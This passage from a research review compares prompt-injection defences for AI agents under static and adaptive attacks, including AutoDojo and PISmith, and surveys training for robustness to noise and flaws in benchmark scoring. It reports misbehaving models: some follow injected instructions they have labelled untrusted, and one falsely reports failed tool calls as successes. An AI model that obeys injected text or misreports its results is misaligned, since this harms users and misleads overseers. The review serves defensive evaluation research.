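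In several rows, the adaptive attack succeeds less often than the static one because Ma and colleagues require AutoDojo to return a newly written injection, even if an old one works better. A real attacker would use whichever worked better, so the higher of the two rates is the fairer estimate, though it is still a minimum.

Progent and ROPE seem to offer the best balance between utility and security in this table, but only ROPE kept that balance on AgentDyn. Progent cut GPT-4o-mini's utility without attack from 46.7% to 6.7% on that benchmark, while ROPE left it at 43.3% and had an adaptive attack success rate of 2.9%. AutoDojo and ROPE share some authors, so an independent test would be useful.

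The other four models were harder to attack. PIGuard's adaptive rate was 10.5% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 5.1% with GPT-5.4-mini and 4.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the adaptive rate was only 1.8% without any defence, so it is hard to tell from that model's results which defences work.

Attacks also succeeded more often when the user's request was vague. With no defence, the static attack succeeded against GPT-4o-mini 43.3% of the time when the user specified everything, 63.9% when the agent had to look up details such as an amount, and 87.5% when the user told it to do whatever a document said. The last figure comes from only four user tasks, none in the travel environment, where attacks succeed least. AgentDyn has twelve tasks of that last kind and shows the same order overall (23.6%, 58.0% and 73.7%), although the order doesn't hold in one of its three environments.

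### Two rates with different denominators

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, report a similar gap. They tested seven defences on the small open model Qwen3-4B. The most successful static attack against each defence had an average success rate of 21.7%, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against defences with low static rates, including PIGuard, MELON and Meta SecAlign.

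He and colleagues measured the static rates on 420 cases. To save money, they ran the adaptive attacks on only 40, which they chose because the undefended model was already vulnerable to them. Part of the rise from the static to the adaptive rates may therefore come from the choice of cases. Taking the highest of several rates also inflates the result, especially with only 40 cases, where each one counts for 2.5 percentage points. Running the static attacks on the same 40 cases would show how much of the gap comes from adaptation.

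It is safer to compare only the adaptive results, because all defences on a given model faced the same 40 cases. Averaged over six adaptive attacks, the success rate was 32.1% with no defence, 33.8% with PIGuard, 20.8% with MELON and 12.5% with Meta SecAlign. PIGuard therefore provided no measurable protection from attackers who adapted to it, although it reduced the average success rate of static attacks from 33.3% to 3.3%.

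He and colleagues also trained their own defence, RETA, which teaches the model to reason about whether its next action follows from the user's request. Its average adaptive rate was 2.9%, but its utility under attack was 55.8%, compared with 69.2% for Meta SecAlign. In some of its failures, the model wrote that an instruction was untrusted and then carried it out. Chen and colleagues similarly found in BrowseSafe++ that some models followed injections they could identify when asked to look for them.

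### Defences trained into the model

Meta SecAlign, SecOPD and RAISED all train a model to behave as if the injection weren't there, but they differ in what the model learns from.

Meta SecAlign, which Sizhe Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives untrusted text its own message type, separate from the user's instructions. Each training example pairs an ordinary user instruction with text that has an injected instruction at its beginning or end. The original model writes one response to the user's instruction and one to the injected instruction, and training makes the first more likely relative to the second. The examples contain no tool calls, so the method relies on the model applying the same distinction to tool results.

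Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, argue that comparing whole responses is too coarse, since a response can answer the user properly and then obey the attacker in its last sentence. SecOPD therefore scores each token. The model being trained writes a response to the attacked input, and a frozen copy of the original model scores the same response as if it had seen the clean input:

A_t = log P_original(z_t | clean input, earlier tokens) − log P_trained(z_t | attacked input, earlier tokens)

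Here z_t is the token at position t, and A_t is its score. If the attacked model gives a token a probability of 50% and the original model would have given it 1%, the score is log(0.01/0.5), or about −3.9, and training makes the token less likely. Tokens that answer the user's real question score near zero or above.

RAISED starts from a different concern, that training against injections makes agents too suspicious of tool results. In one of Dhouib and colleagues' examples, an agent has to retrieve a verification code to change a password. The original model finds the code with its tools and finishes the job, but a model trained to resist injections stops and asks the user for it. To prevent this, the original model first writes and solves 10,000 tool-use tasks, many of which require following legitimate guidance in a tool result. It then writes injections for those results. The trained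 copy sees the tool results with or without the injections and minimises:

Loss = sum over tokens of D_KL(q_t ‖ p_t)

q_t is the original model's probability distribution for the next token in the clean run, and p_t is the trained model's distribution at the same point. D_KL measures how far apart the two distributions are and is zero when they match. The trained model therefore learns to ignore the injection and leave everything else unchanged, including the original model's mistakes.

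On AgentDojo with Gemma, RAISED lowered the static attack success rate from 39.5% to 1.0% and raised utility under attack from 64.0% to 80.5%. Utility without attack fell by one point, to 83.5%. Meta SecAlign's training recipe lowered attack success almost as much, to 1.1%, but utility without attack fell to 77.3%. Dhouib and colleagues gave that recipe far less training than its creators did. On Nvidia's Nemotron model, doubling the training lowered attack success from 4.0% to 0.7%, but the model's score on a programming test fell from 64.6% to 13.4%.

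How much a defense reduces utility seems to depend on the model. Peng and colleagues found that Meta SecAlign did not reduce Qwen3.6-27B's utility on AgentDojo, and Dhouib and colleagues found the same with Qwen3.8-27B. On Qwen3.8-27B, marking untrusted text with Spotlighting reduced static attack success to 0.9%, the same as RAISED, but on Gemma it made attacks slightly more successful.

There is less evidence that these defences withstand adaptive attacks than static ones. SecOPD's main result comes from PISmith, an attack that trains a separate language model against each defence. With ten attempts per example, it succeeded on 9.0% of examples against SecOPD, 94.0% against Meta SecAlign and 97.9% against the undefended model. This is a large improvement, but the test used a text benchmark with no tools. On AgentDojo, Peng and colleagues ran only a static attack, and SecOPD's lead shrank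 to 4.7% against 5.5%, a difference of about eight cases out of the 949 in a later version of the benchmark. They don't claim to have solved the problem, and they expect stronger attacks.

Dhouib and colleagues also tried PISmith, but it never succeeded during training against most combinations of model and defence. When every attempt fails, all attempts get the same score, so training can't favour the ones that came closest. The researchers write that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and claim only that RAISED resists static attacks. This caution seems right, because PISmith worked well against Meta SecAlign in another setting.

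### A protocol for defences outside the model

Restrictive defences such as Progent and CaMeL leave the model unchanged and put a check between it and its tools. Narisetty and colleagues argue that researchers have tested these defences mostly with static attacks, and propose a standard adaptive test in which the attacker knows the defence and its policy and uses several families of attack. Evaluators would report attack success, the share of utility the agent keeps, how often the user is asked to approve an action, and the extra computation required. The number of approval requests matters because people who get too many stop reading them.

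The first experiment covers a small part of this plan. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model, on the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo environments, and ran everything three times. The average attack success rate was 25.8% with no defence and 4.2% with Progent. An attack they wrote specifically for Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. With Progent, utility under attack fell from 45.2% to about 26%, and the agent needed around 15 times as many model calls.

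Narisetty and colleagues say only that the result is consistent with the idea that such defences are harder to beat. The attack was only weakly adaptive, because it used a single hand-written template that nobody revised after failures. The agent itself may also have been less likely to follow it than the standard attack, which would explain the lower rate. In the workspace environment, no attack succeeded under any condition, even without Progent, so a third of the average is no evidence about the defence. On Slack, the drop from 10.8% to 4.2% is a difference of eight runs out of 120. Narisetty and colleagues also work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle. Their finding does agree with AutoDojo's, where a stronger search also failed to raise the attack success rate against Progent on GPT-4o-mini.

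### The case against adaptive tests

Developers have practical reasons to keep using static tests. Adaptive attacks are expensive, which is why He and colleagues used 40 cases instead of 420 and why Ma and colleagues ran each test only once. Adaptive attacks can also be hard to reproduce, especially when human experts help design them, as in Nasr and colleagues' work. A low attack success rate may also reflect an unskilled attacker rather than a robust agent.

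Ma and colleagues' data show how serious this last problem is. AutoDojo's success rate against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini stayed between 24.9% and 28.0% when the language model writing its attacks was changed, and rose from 26.0% to 30.8% when the number of rounds increased from two to twelve. The attack method mattered much more. Against DataFilter, AutoDojo succeeded 33.4% of the time and the static attack 12.6%, while the best of four earlier adaptive methods, given the same budget as AutoDojo, succeeded only 5.7% of the time. A developer who had used only the earlier methods would have concluded that adapting the attack made it weaker. Those methods normally use larger budgets, and the two that train an attacker did better with them, but AutoDojo remained the strongest attack against eight of the ten defences.

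These objections are good reasons to publish the attacker's budget and what the attacker could observe, and to compare defences only under the same attack. They don't make static results stronger evidence of security, because a real attacker won't stick to the published text. Publishing successful adaptive attacks, as Ma and colleagues do, makes a test easier to repeat, but it also turns those attacks into another fixed set that developers can train against. Static tests are most useful for rejecting weak defences with little effort. For example, Spotlighting let through 51.7% of static attacks on GPT-4o-mini, which was enough to rule it out for that model without an adaptive attack.

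## Training agents for robustness

Meta SecAlign, SecOPD and RAISED include planted instructions in a model's training so that it learns to ignore them. Other researchers have trained agents with vague users and failing tools. They argue that the weakness found by robustness benchmarks comes from training, because developers train agents on carefully written requests and tools that always work, then deploy them where requests are vague and tools break. They therefore think training should include these disturbances, as the tests do.

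### What an agent learns in a clean environment

The clearest evidence comes from Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open model with 560 billion parameters. Meituan tested three versions of the model: one before reinforcement learning (in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards its successes), one trained this way only in clean environments, and one also trained with noise.

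| | Before reinforcement learning | After clean training | After training with noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VitaBench, clean | 10.0 | 28.6 | 29.3 |
| VitaBench, noisy | 6.3 | 13.3 | 20.5 |
| Relative loss | 37% | 53% | 30% |
| τ²-Bench, clean | 78.8 | 87.1 | 88.2 |
| τ²-Bench, noisy | 58.8 | 62.2 | 67.1 |
| Relative loss | 25% | 29% | 24% |

Clean training nearly tripled the VitaBench score, but the relative loss under noise rose from 37% to 53%. The model also improved under noise, but much less than in clean conditions. The 37% is a rough baseline because it is calculated from very low scores. The two trained versions are easier to compare because their clean scores are almost equal and their noisy scores differ by seven points.

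Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* that agents trained by imitating recorded runs also got worse when the requests, tools or feedback changed, so the problem isn't specific to reinforcement learning.

Some developers instead remove tool failures from training. The method in *Tool-Aware Optimization with Entropy Guidance for Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discards every training run in which a tool call fails to execute, on the grounds that such runs teach the model nothing and make training less stable. Its agents solve competition maths problems by writing code, so a failed call presumably means that the model wrote bad code. A timeout in a shop's database is different, because the agent didn't cause it but still has to deal with it. Meituan combines the two approaches by excluding failed tool calls from what its model imitates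 when it first learns from recorded runs, and adding noise only later, during reinforcement learning.

### A method from robotics

Roboticists faced this problem first, because robots trained in a simulator often fail in the real world. According to *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017), Jakobi proposed in 1997 to address it by completely randomising every part of the simulator that has no basis in reality and slightly randomising the parts that do.

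Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, applied the idea to images. They trained an object detector only on simulated scenes with random, unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within 1.5 cm. They reasoned that with enough variety in the simulator, the real world may look to the model like one more variation. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) adds that engineers usually calibrate the simulator against the physical robot first, so that the random variations cover the real conditions.

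*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies domain randomisation to tool use, and *Bench2Robust* uses its controlled failures for training as well as evaluation. The analogy with robotics is imperfect, though. A robot that has to find a box can learn to ignore the colour of the table, since the colour never changes what it should do. An agent's training has to teach it both to ignore irrelevant detail and to choose the right response to problems such as a timeout or a false price.

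### PALADIN: imitating written recoveries

One way to teach an agent to recover from failures is to show it examples. *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) started from ToolBench, a large collection of tasks that use web services. It inserted failures such as timeouts, server errors and malformed data into recorded runs, then cut each run off at its first failure. GPT-5 wrote the rest of each run and marked every corrective step "Recovery".

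The teacher worked from a list of more than 55 failures and recommended responses that the researchers compiled from developer forums, documentation and engineering blogs. For example, if a service reports too many requests, the agent should wait as long as the service specifies, or wait longer after each attempt. If the service rejects the agent's access key, the agent should stop and report the problem, because trying again won't help.

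This produced about 50,000 runs, of which 80% contained a failure and 20% went smoothly. The researchers trained four open models to predict the text of these runs, with an extra term for the recovery steps:

Loss = L_SFT + λ × L_rec

L_SFT is the usual penalty for assigning low probability to the text of a successful run. L_rec is the same penalty for the text after the recovery markers, and λ sets its weight. To preserve the model's existing abilities, the researchers used LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added weights.

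The software also uses the list of failures while the agent is running. If a tool fails, the software finds the most similar failure in the list and applies the recovery that goes with it.

The table shows the percentage of failures that agents recovered from on PaladinEval, the researchers' own benchmark. The CRITIC column is their version of an earlier method, in which a second model checks each tool call and the agent picks a response from a list of recommended recoveries. The agent in this version is not trained on failures.

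| Model | Original | Trained on successful runs | CRITIC | PALADIN without the store | PALADIN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8 | 32.8 | 76.3 | 61.4 | 89.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 37.7 | 33.5 | 81.7 | 73.3 | 94.7 |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9 | 51.4 | 89.9 | 81.2 | 96.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8 | 49.2 | 63.4 | 48.6 | 79.8 |

Gemma's rise from 32.8% to 89.7% is a gain of 57 percentage points, or 174% in relative terms, though Vuddanti and colleagues describe it as a relative gain of 57%. The share of failures that Gemma falsely reported as successes fell from 71% before training to 17% afterward. They give Gemma's task success as 78.4% in the results table but 87.4% in the text.

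The table suggests that the store helps at least as much as the training. Without it, all four trained models recover less often than CRITIC, which gives an untrained agent a list of recoveries 70% of the time. Llama without the store does no better than Llama trained only on successful runs. Using both training and the store works better than using either alone, but a developer who can't afford to train a model could get much of the benefit from a good list of recoveries.

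The absolute numbers are less convincing. GPT-5 wrote the recoveries, simulated the tools and graded the results, and its grading instructions specified which recovery to expect. This gives an advantage to a model trained to write recoveries in GPT-5's style from the same kind of list. The tasks are also short, with PALADIN's agents taking about three steps on average.

The researchers also tried training on the failures without the teacher's recoveries. The agents learned to retry once but seldom switched tools or changed their plan. The researchers give no figures for this experiment, but the result fits the point about robots and tables, since seeing a failure doesn't teach an agent what to do about it.

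### NoisyAgent: clean and noisy attempts at the same task

Reinforcement learning can train a model without a teacher, because the model finds its own ways to recover and a grader rewards the attempts that work. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen et al.) uses reinforcement learning in a method called NoisyAgent.

In ordinary training of this kind, the model makes many attempts at one task, called rollouts, and each gets a reward, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training makes the choices in above-average rollouts more likely and those in below-average rollouts less likely. NoisyAgent builds on a version called GSPO, which limits how far one update can change the probability of a whole rollout. It adds five things:

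1. **User noise.** Before a rollout starts, a language model makes the simulated user ambiguous, inconsistent or redundant, as in AgentNoiseBench, without changing the goal of the task.
2. **Tool noise.** During the rollout, the language model alters some tool results with AgentNoiseBench's kinds of tool noise, such as errors and false data.
3. **Mixing.** Only some rollouts of each task receive noise. The share starts at zero and never exceeds half.
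4. **Separate normalisation.** Training compares clean rollouts only with clean ones, and noisy rollouts only with noisy ones.
5. **Scheduling.** The noise becomes more difficult and more common once the model copes with the current level.

The fourth step uses these formulas:

A_i = (r_i − μ_clean) / σ_clean, for a clean rollout i

A_j = (r_j − μ_noisy) / σ_noisy, for a noisy rollout j

Here r is the rollout's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. A is the advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages what the model did.

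Suppose a task has eight rollouts. Three of the four clean ones succeed, and one of the four noisy ones does. The clean group has a mean of 0.75 and the noisy group a mean of 0.25, and both have a standard deviation of 0.43. The advantages are:

| Rollout | Separate groups | One group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean success | +0.58 | +1 |
| Clean failure | −1.73 | −1 |
| Noisy success | +1.73 | +1 |
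| Noisy failure | −0.58 | −1 |

When clean and noisy rollouts are grouped separately, a success under noise gets three times the credit of a clean success, because success was rarer under noise. If training pooled all eight rollouts, it would penalise the noisy ones partly for the noise they were given.

Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, pool clean and noisy rollouts in the same group. Their groups are mostly clean with a few noisy rollouts, and they don't want the noisy failures to form a separate contrast. Separate groups have a drawback when noise is rare or severe. If every noisy rollout fails, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from them. Neither team reports a direct comparison of the two choices.

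For the fifth step, Chen and colleagues track the gap between clean and noisy success:

Δ = success rate of clean rollouts − success rate of noisy rollouts

The noise increases when Δ, the success rate on clean rollouts minus the success rate on noisy ones, falls below 0.05. If 60% of clean rollouts and 52% of noisy ones succeed, Δ is 0.08 and the noise stays the same. If noisy success then rises to 56% while clean success stays at 60%, Δ falls to 0.04 and the noise increases.

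A fixed threshold can be unreachable on very hard tasks. The untrained 8B model completes only 1.75% of VitaBench's clean travel tasks, so its gap can't reach 5 points, however badly noise affects it. The measured gap can also fall below the threshold by chance. The paper's appendix lists 16 tasks per batch and 32 rollouts per task (the main text lists 32 and 64). With the appendix's settings and success rates near 50%, the gap in a single batch would have a standard error of about 4 points. The researchers don't say how many batches they average over.

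### Better agents or sturdier ones?

Chen and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, and tested them on the standard benchmarks and their noisy versions from AgentNoiseBench. The table shows the 8B model's clean and noisy success rates, with the relative loss in brackets.

| Tasks | Untrained | GSPO (clean training) | NoisyAgent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| τ² retail | 35.31 → 24.12 (32%) | 46.49 → 31.80 (32%) | 47.59 → 36.40 (24%) |
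| τ² airline | 27.00 → 23.00 (15%) | 37.50 → 32.50 (13%) | 40.00 → 38.00 (5%) |
| τ² telecom | 22.59 → 21.05 (7%) | 39.04 → 34.43 (12%) | 40.79 → 38.38 (6%) |
| Vita delivery | 13.75 → 11.75 (15%) | 21.25 → 16.00 (25%) | 22.25 → 21.50 (3%) |
| Vita in-store | 15.50 → 8.50 (45%) | 23.00 → 15.00 (35%) | 24.00 → 16.25 (32%) |
| Vita travel | 1.75 → 0.75 (57%) | 4.50 → 2.75 (39%) | 5.00 → 4.75 (5%) |

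A higher score under noise can mean that an agent is better at the task, that noise affects it less, or both. Relative loss, the share of its clean score that an agent loses under noise, helps to separate the two. On retail, clean training raised the noisy score by almost 8 points, but the model still lost 32% of its clean score, as it had before training, so it became more capable but not more robust. NoisyAgent scored 4.6 points higher than GSPO under noise. If it had lost the same share of its clean score as GSPO, its small lead on clean tasks would have put it only about 0.75 points ahead. The other 3.85 points come from losing a smaller share to noise.

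In absolute terms, the untrained model and NoisyAgent each lost 11.2 points on retail, while GSPO lost 14.7. By that measure, clean training made the model more fragile, and noisy training only returned it to the untrained model's level.

The 32B model shows the same pattern. Its relative loss, averaged over the six sets of tasks, was 25% before training, 24% after GSPO and 15% after NoisyAgent, compared with 23%, 23% and 14% for the 8B model. On retail, the 32B model scored 37.72% under noise with GSPO and 43.20% with NoisyAgent.

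NoisyAgent had the highest score in all 12 comparisons under noise and in all 12 on clean tasks, where it led the best alternative by 0.5 to 2 points. These 24 results are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they come from only two models trained with NoisyAgent, and the researchers don't report repeating the training. The models had also trained on most of AgentNoiseBench's noise categories, and some of the same researchers worked on both the benchmark and NoisyAgent. The tasks may have been familiar too, because the appendix lists training tasks from τ²-Bench and VitaBench themselves, although the main text describes training on synthetic tasks. Any advantage from familiar tasks would have helped GSPO as well, so it doesn't explain the gap between the two methods.

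Dong and colleagues partly tested the claim that training with noise also improves performance on clean tasks. They reproduced NoisyAgent because its weights aren't public. Their version scored 35.6% on BFCL V4, a function-calling benchmark, compared with 40.4% for the untrained model. They didn't test a model trained with GSPO on the same tasks without noise, so the drop may come from the narrow set of training tasks rather than from the noise.

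Results for the training method Agent-Reflex show why the distinction between capability and robustness matters. Its training data includes errors modeled on 24,510 real error messages from agents' runs on nine benchmarks. It also includes examples in which the model continues from its own mistakes after a hint about how to recover, with the hint removed before training. On τ²-Bench, the resulting 8B model scores 62.1% on clean tasks and 45.9% under noise, compared with 42.8% and 37.6% for NoisyAgent. Agent-Reflex therefore loses 26% of its clean score to noise, while NoisyAgent loses 12%. The untrained model loses 23%, so by relative loss Agent-Reflex is no more robust than the model it started from. A shop would still do better with Agent-Reflex on tasks like these because it completes more of them under noise.

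### What changed in the agent's behaviour

Under noise, the untrained 8B model made 13.9 tool calls per retail task, about twice as many as on clean tasks. Training with GSPO hardly changed this number, while training with NoisyAgent reduced it to 11.4. The NoisyAgent-trained model also wrote messages about twice as long, but most of the text these models produce is reasoning, so its total output rose by only about 18%.

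NoisyAgent completed 23 retail tasks under noise that the untrained model didn't. In 78% of them, the untrained model had gathered everything it needed and then failed to act. In one retail task, a customer wanted to return a keyboard and a mouse from two different orders while the shop's tools intermittently failed. The untrained model verified the customer's identity, found both orders and got confirmation, but then started recommending desk lamps and discussing student discounts, and never processed the returns. NoisyAgent processed both as soon as the customer confirmed.

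Chen and colleagues conclude that noise mainly disrupts the step from understanding to action. But they compared NoisyAgent with the untrained model, not with GSPO. Ordinary training may also teach an agent to finish what it has started, so these cases don't show that the noise was responsible.

### How much noise training can tolerate

The researchers then removed parts of NoisyAgent one at a time and tested each version on VitaBench's delivery tasks with the 8B model.

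| Version | Noisy | Clean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 21.50 | 22.25 |
| Fixed noise level, no schedule | 20.00 | 21.50 |
| No noise | 16.00 | 21.25 |
| Noise in every rollout | 13.25 | 14.75 |
| No training | 11.75 | 13.75 |

Training with noise in every rollout raised the noisy score by only 1.5 points, compared with 9.75 for the full method. Even on the noisy test, this version did worse than the one trained without noise. Mixing clean and noisy rollouts seems to matter much more than the schedule, which added 1.5 points, or six runs out of 400, and could easily be chance. However, removing the clean rollouts may also have disabled the schedule, because without them there is no gap to measure within the training batch.

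In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a simpler disturbance to test how much noise training can tolerate. Their agent, a 3B model, searches for flights, restaurants and accommodation to plan trips that meet a budget and other constraints. During training, each tool call had a fixed chance of returning a message that the tool was unavailable. They varied this chance from 0% to 10%, then tested the trained agents with tools that always worked. Performance was fairly stable up to 5%. At 10%, the agent learned more slowly and less steadily, and its final success rate was clearly lower.

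Wu and colleagues' 10% error rate applies to each call, so it can't be compared directly with NoisyAgent's cap, which allows noise in up to half of rollouts. The recorded runs from which Wu and colleagues' agents first learned averaged 9.2 calls. At that length, a 5% error rate leaves about 62% of rollouts free of errors, and a 10% rate leaves about 38%. Performance therefore held up at 5%, when most rollouts were error-free, and fell at 10%, when most contained an error, which is consistent with NoisyAgent's cap. The match may be partly luck, since the number of calls changes during training and an agent can often get past an error by calling again.

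The two experiments also measured different things. Wu and colleagues tested only with working tools, so they measured how much the errors in training reduced performance, not whether practice with them made the agent better at handling failures. Their training applied the same error rate throughout and compared all eight rollouts of a task in one group, so a good plan could score lower than a worse one because its tools happened to fail. NoisyAgent's schedule and separate groups reduce both problems.

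Wu and colleagues think that frequent errors leave the model with too few successes to learn from. This probably explains part of NoisyAgent's result too, but perhaps not all of it. In four attempts per task, the untrained 8B model solved 18% of the noisy delivery tasks at least once, compared with 22% of the clean ones, so noise at that level would have made successes only a little scarcer. The noise in training may have been harsher than in the test, or it may have made the updates less stable, as Chen and colleagues suggest.

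Training only on perturbed examples doesn't always reduce clean accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues trained a 3B model this way, its clean accuracy was 64.3%, compared with 63.8% after ordinary training. Their examples had misspelled requests, duplicate tools and misleading descriptions, but the model could still earn rewards because each example needed only a correct tool call and the reward depended on the tool's name and arguments. An agent on a long task may earn nothing if a single fault stops it from finishing.

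## How scoring and test construction change the result

Clean training made Chen and colleagues' 8B model more fragile on retail tasks by absolute loss, but not by relative loss. Comparisons between benchmarks can also depend on the choice between absolute and relative loss, and on several other choices unrelated to the agent.

### Points or percentages

Xu and colleagues found that the average score across ten models fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon. The drop was much larger on APEX-Agents in points (15.3 against 6.6), but larger on Toolathlon as a percentage of the original score (26.4% against 21.8%).

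Relative loss makes sense if noise ruins a fixed share of the runs that would otherwise succeed. If that share is a fifth, an agent with a clean score of 80% loses 16 points and one with 30% loses 6, so absolute loss would make the weaker agent look more robust only because it had fewer successes to lose. However, an operator who has to repair failed jobs may care more about the shortfall from a perfect score. That shortfall rose by about half on APEX-Agents, from 29.7 to 45.0, but by only 9% on Toolathlon, from 75.0 to 81.6.

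The order of averaging also changes the result. The 26.4% is the percentage loss in the models' average score. Averaging the models' ten individual percentage losses instead gives 29.9% for Toolathlon and 21.6% for APEX-Agents, which nearly doubles the gap between the benchmarks.

Xu and colleagues say that APEX-Agents gives partial credit, while Toolathlon is pass/fail. But eight of the ten clean APEX-Agents scores are multiples of four. Pass/fail grading of 25 tasks would produce such scores, while partial credit rarely would. If the clean runs were graded pass/fail and the perturbed runs got partial credit, the published figure understates the loss on APEX-Agents.

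### Caps and worst cases

Rabanser and colleagues cap their robustness ratios at 1, which can also hide errors in the data. In AgentNoiseBench, Wang and colleagues list delivery scores for 17 model configurations under five kinds of user noise, and 58 of the 85 noisy scores are higher than the clean score. The average score rises from 38.0 without noise to 40.6 with it. Capping each ratio would turn this 7% rise into an apparent loss of 3.5%.

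The clean scores in this comparison are probably too low, since delivery agents are unlikely to do better this often with customers who confuse them. o3's two different clean scores on the delivery tasks were an earlier sign of this. Wang and colleagues don't cap their scores, so a reader can spot the problem.

Averaging scores across perturbations can hide a large drop under one of them. Suppose two agents both score 80% on clean tasks. One scores 75% under each of 12 perturbations, while the other scores 80% under eleven of them and 20% under the twelfth. Both average 75% across the perturbations, but their worst-case scores are 75% and 20%.

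Worst-case scores are biased downward, because the lowest of several uncertain scores is usually low partly by chance. Suppose an agent has a 55% chance of success on every task under each of 12 perturbations, and each score comes from 25 runs. The standard error of each score is about 10 points, and the lowest of the 12 will be about 16 points too low on average. Researchers can correct for this by repeating the worst perturbation and reporting only the new runs.

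### What counts as the right response

Some benchmarks differ on what the agent should have done. In *BioAgent Bench*, Fa, Čuljak and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten complete jobs in biological data analysis, such as finding genetic variants or identifying the species in a sample. To test robustness, they ran GPT-5.2 with some input files corrupted, decoy files added, or the prompt padded with unnecessary text. They wanted an agent that found corrupted data to report it and stop.

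The agent identified the corruption in seven of the ten jobs. In at least four of those seven, it carried on, typically by trying another analysis or downloading replacement reference data. In another, it stopped because the file was unusable. Fa and colleagues describe only one run, on single-cell data, as showing the behaviour they wanted. The agent therefore scores 70% for noticing corruption and much less for responding correctly.

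Other benchmarks would reward some of those workarounds. The table shows how two kinds of behaviour would fare.

| Test | Right response | Agent stops and reports the problem | Agent finds another way to finish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentNoiseBench | Complete the task | Fails | Passes |
| AgentPerturb, missing information | Ask the user, then finish | Fails | May get no credit |
| ToolMaze, permanent fault, substitute available | Use the substitute | Fails | Passes |
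| ToolMaze, permanent fault, no substitute | Stop | Passes | Fails |
| BioAgent Bench, corrupted data | Flag the problem and stop | Passes | Fails |

Benchmarks also disagree about ambiguous requests. Wang and colleagues found that ambiguity did limited damage, which they attribute to agents' ability to infer what the user probably meant. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) can count acting on such an inference as an error. In one example, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about the Q3 plan, and the thread contains two messages from Alice with the same subject. Forwarding either one without asking counts as an unauthorised action, even if the agent guesses right.

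These standards suit different work. A wrong guess about a food order does little harm, while a medical analysis of corrupted data could mislead a doctor. But training an agent to meet one standard could lower its score on another, and a single success rate wouldn't show why. Results would be easier to compare if benchmarks reported completed tasks, justified stops and unjustified stops separately.

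### Unsolvable tasks and wrong answer keys

Benchmarks often use a language model to check that perturbed tasks are still solvable, as AgentPerturb does, and every unsolvable task the model fails to catch adds to the measured loss. If 10% of the perturbed tasks on APEX-Agents were unsolvable, an agent unaffected by noise would still appear to lose 10%, and the measured loss of 21.8% would correspond to a real loss of about 13% (1 − 0.782/0.9).

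A model that writes a test may have an advantage in taking it. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to generate the tasks in ToolMaze, and the same two models ranked highest overall. Familiarity with the tasks probably doesn't explain much of this, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.1 both beat them on the clean tasks.

Even the host benchmark's answer key can be wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a τ²-bench task in which a traveller asks the agent to cancel two reservations and give the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The agent made the right changes and reported $708, the sum of the two other flights ($402 and $306). It failed because the answer key requires 1628, which includes the cost of the reservations the traveller wanted to cancel.

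Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in them, such as wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. Removing these tasks improved accuracy, predictability and safety, but did not reliably improve consistency or robustness.

The formulas help explain this pattern. Suppose half of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong, so that every run of those tasks fails. An agent whose true success rate falls from 80% to 60% under noise will appear to fall from 40% to 30%. Its relative loss is still 25%, but its absolute loss is 10 percentage points instead of 20. Tasks that an agent always fails also get a perfect outcome consistency score, so removing them can make the agent look less consistent. Actual results won't match this arithmetic exactly because agents can sometimes pass an ambiguous task.

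*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) compares two manual searches for benchmark errors with searches by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each failed run, the models read the run's record, the policy and the answer key, then decide whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. They don't check runs marked as successes, so they can't find errors that let a bad run pass.

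*Veritas* (2026) found that in 24 of the airline tasks in τ²-bench, the correct solution makes no change to the database, so the grader can't distinguish a correct run from one in which the agent does nothing. This is a serious flaw in a robustness test, because an agent that gives up as soon as noise appears would pass these tasks.

### Simulated users and model judges

Simulated customers make benchmarks cheap to run, but they don't behave much like people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users, keeping the tasks, agent and grader the same. The simulated users were more cooperative and more uniform, gave more information up front, and seldom objected when the agent made a mistake. Agents succeeded more often with simulated users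 than with people.

Zhou and colleagues measured the effect on success rates by sorting tasks into five levels of difficulty and averaging the gap between simulated and human users across the levels, weighted by the number of tasks in each. With GPT-4o as the customer, the average gap was 9.6 percentage points. The same measure showed a gap of 8.1 points between different groups of people. For the better simulators, the difference in behaviour is therefore much clearer than the difference in success rates. The people were paid volunteers following a script, and real customers may be harder to serve. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which made a similar comparison on τ-bench's retail tasks, still concludes that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people.

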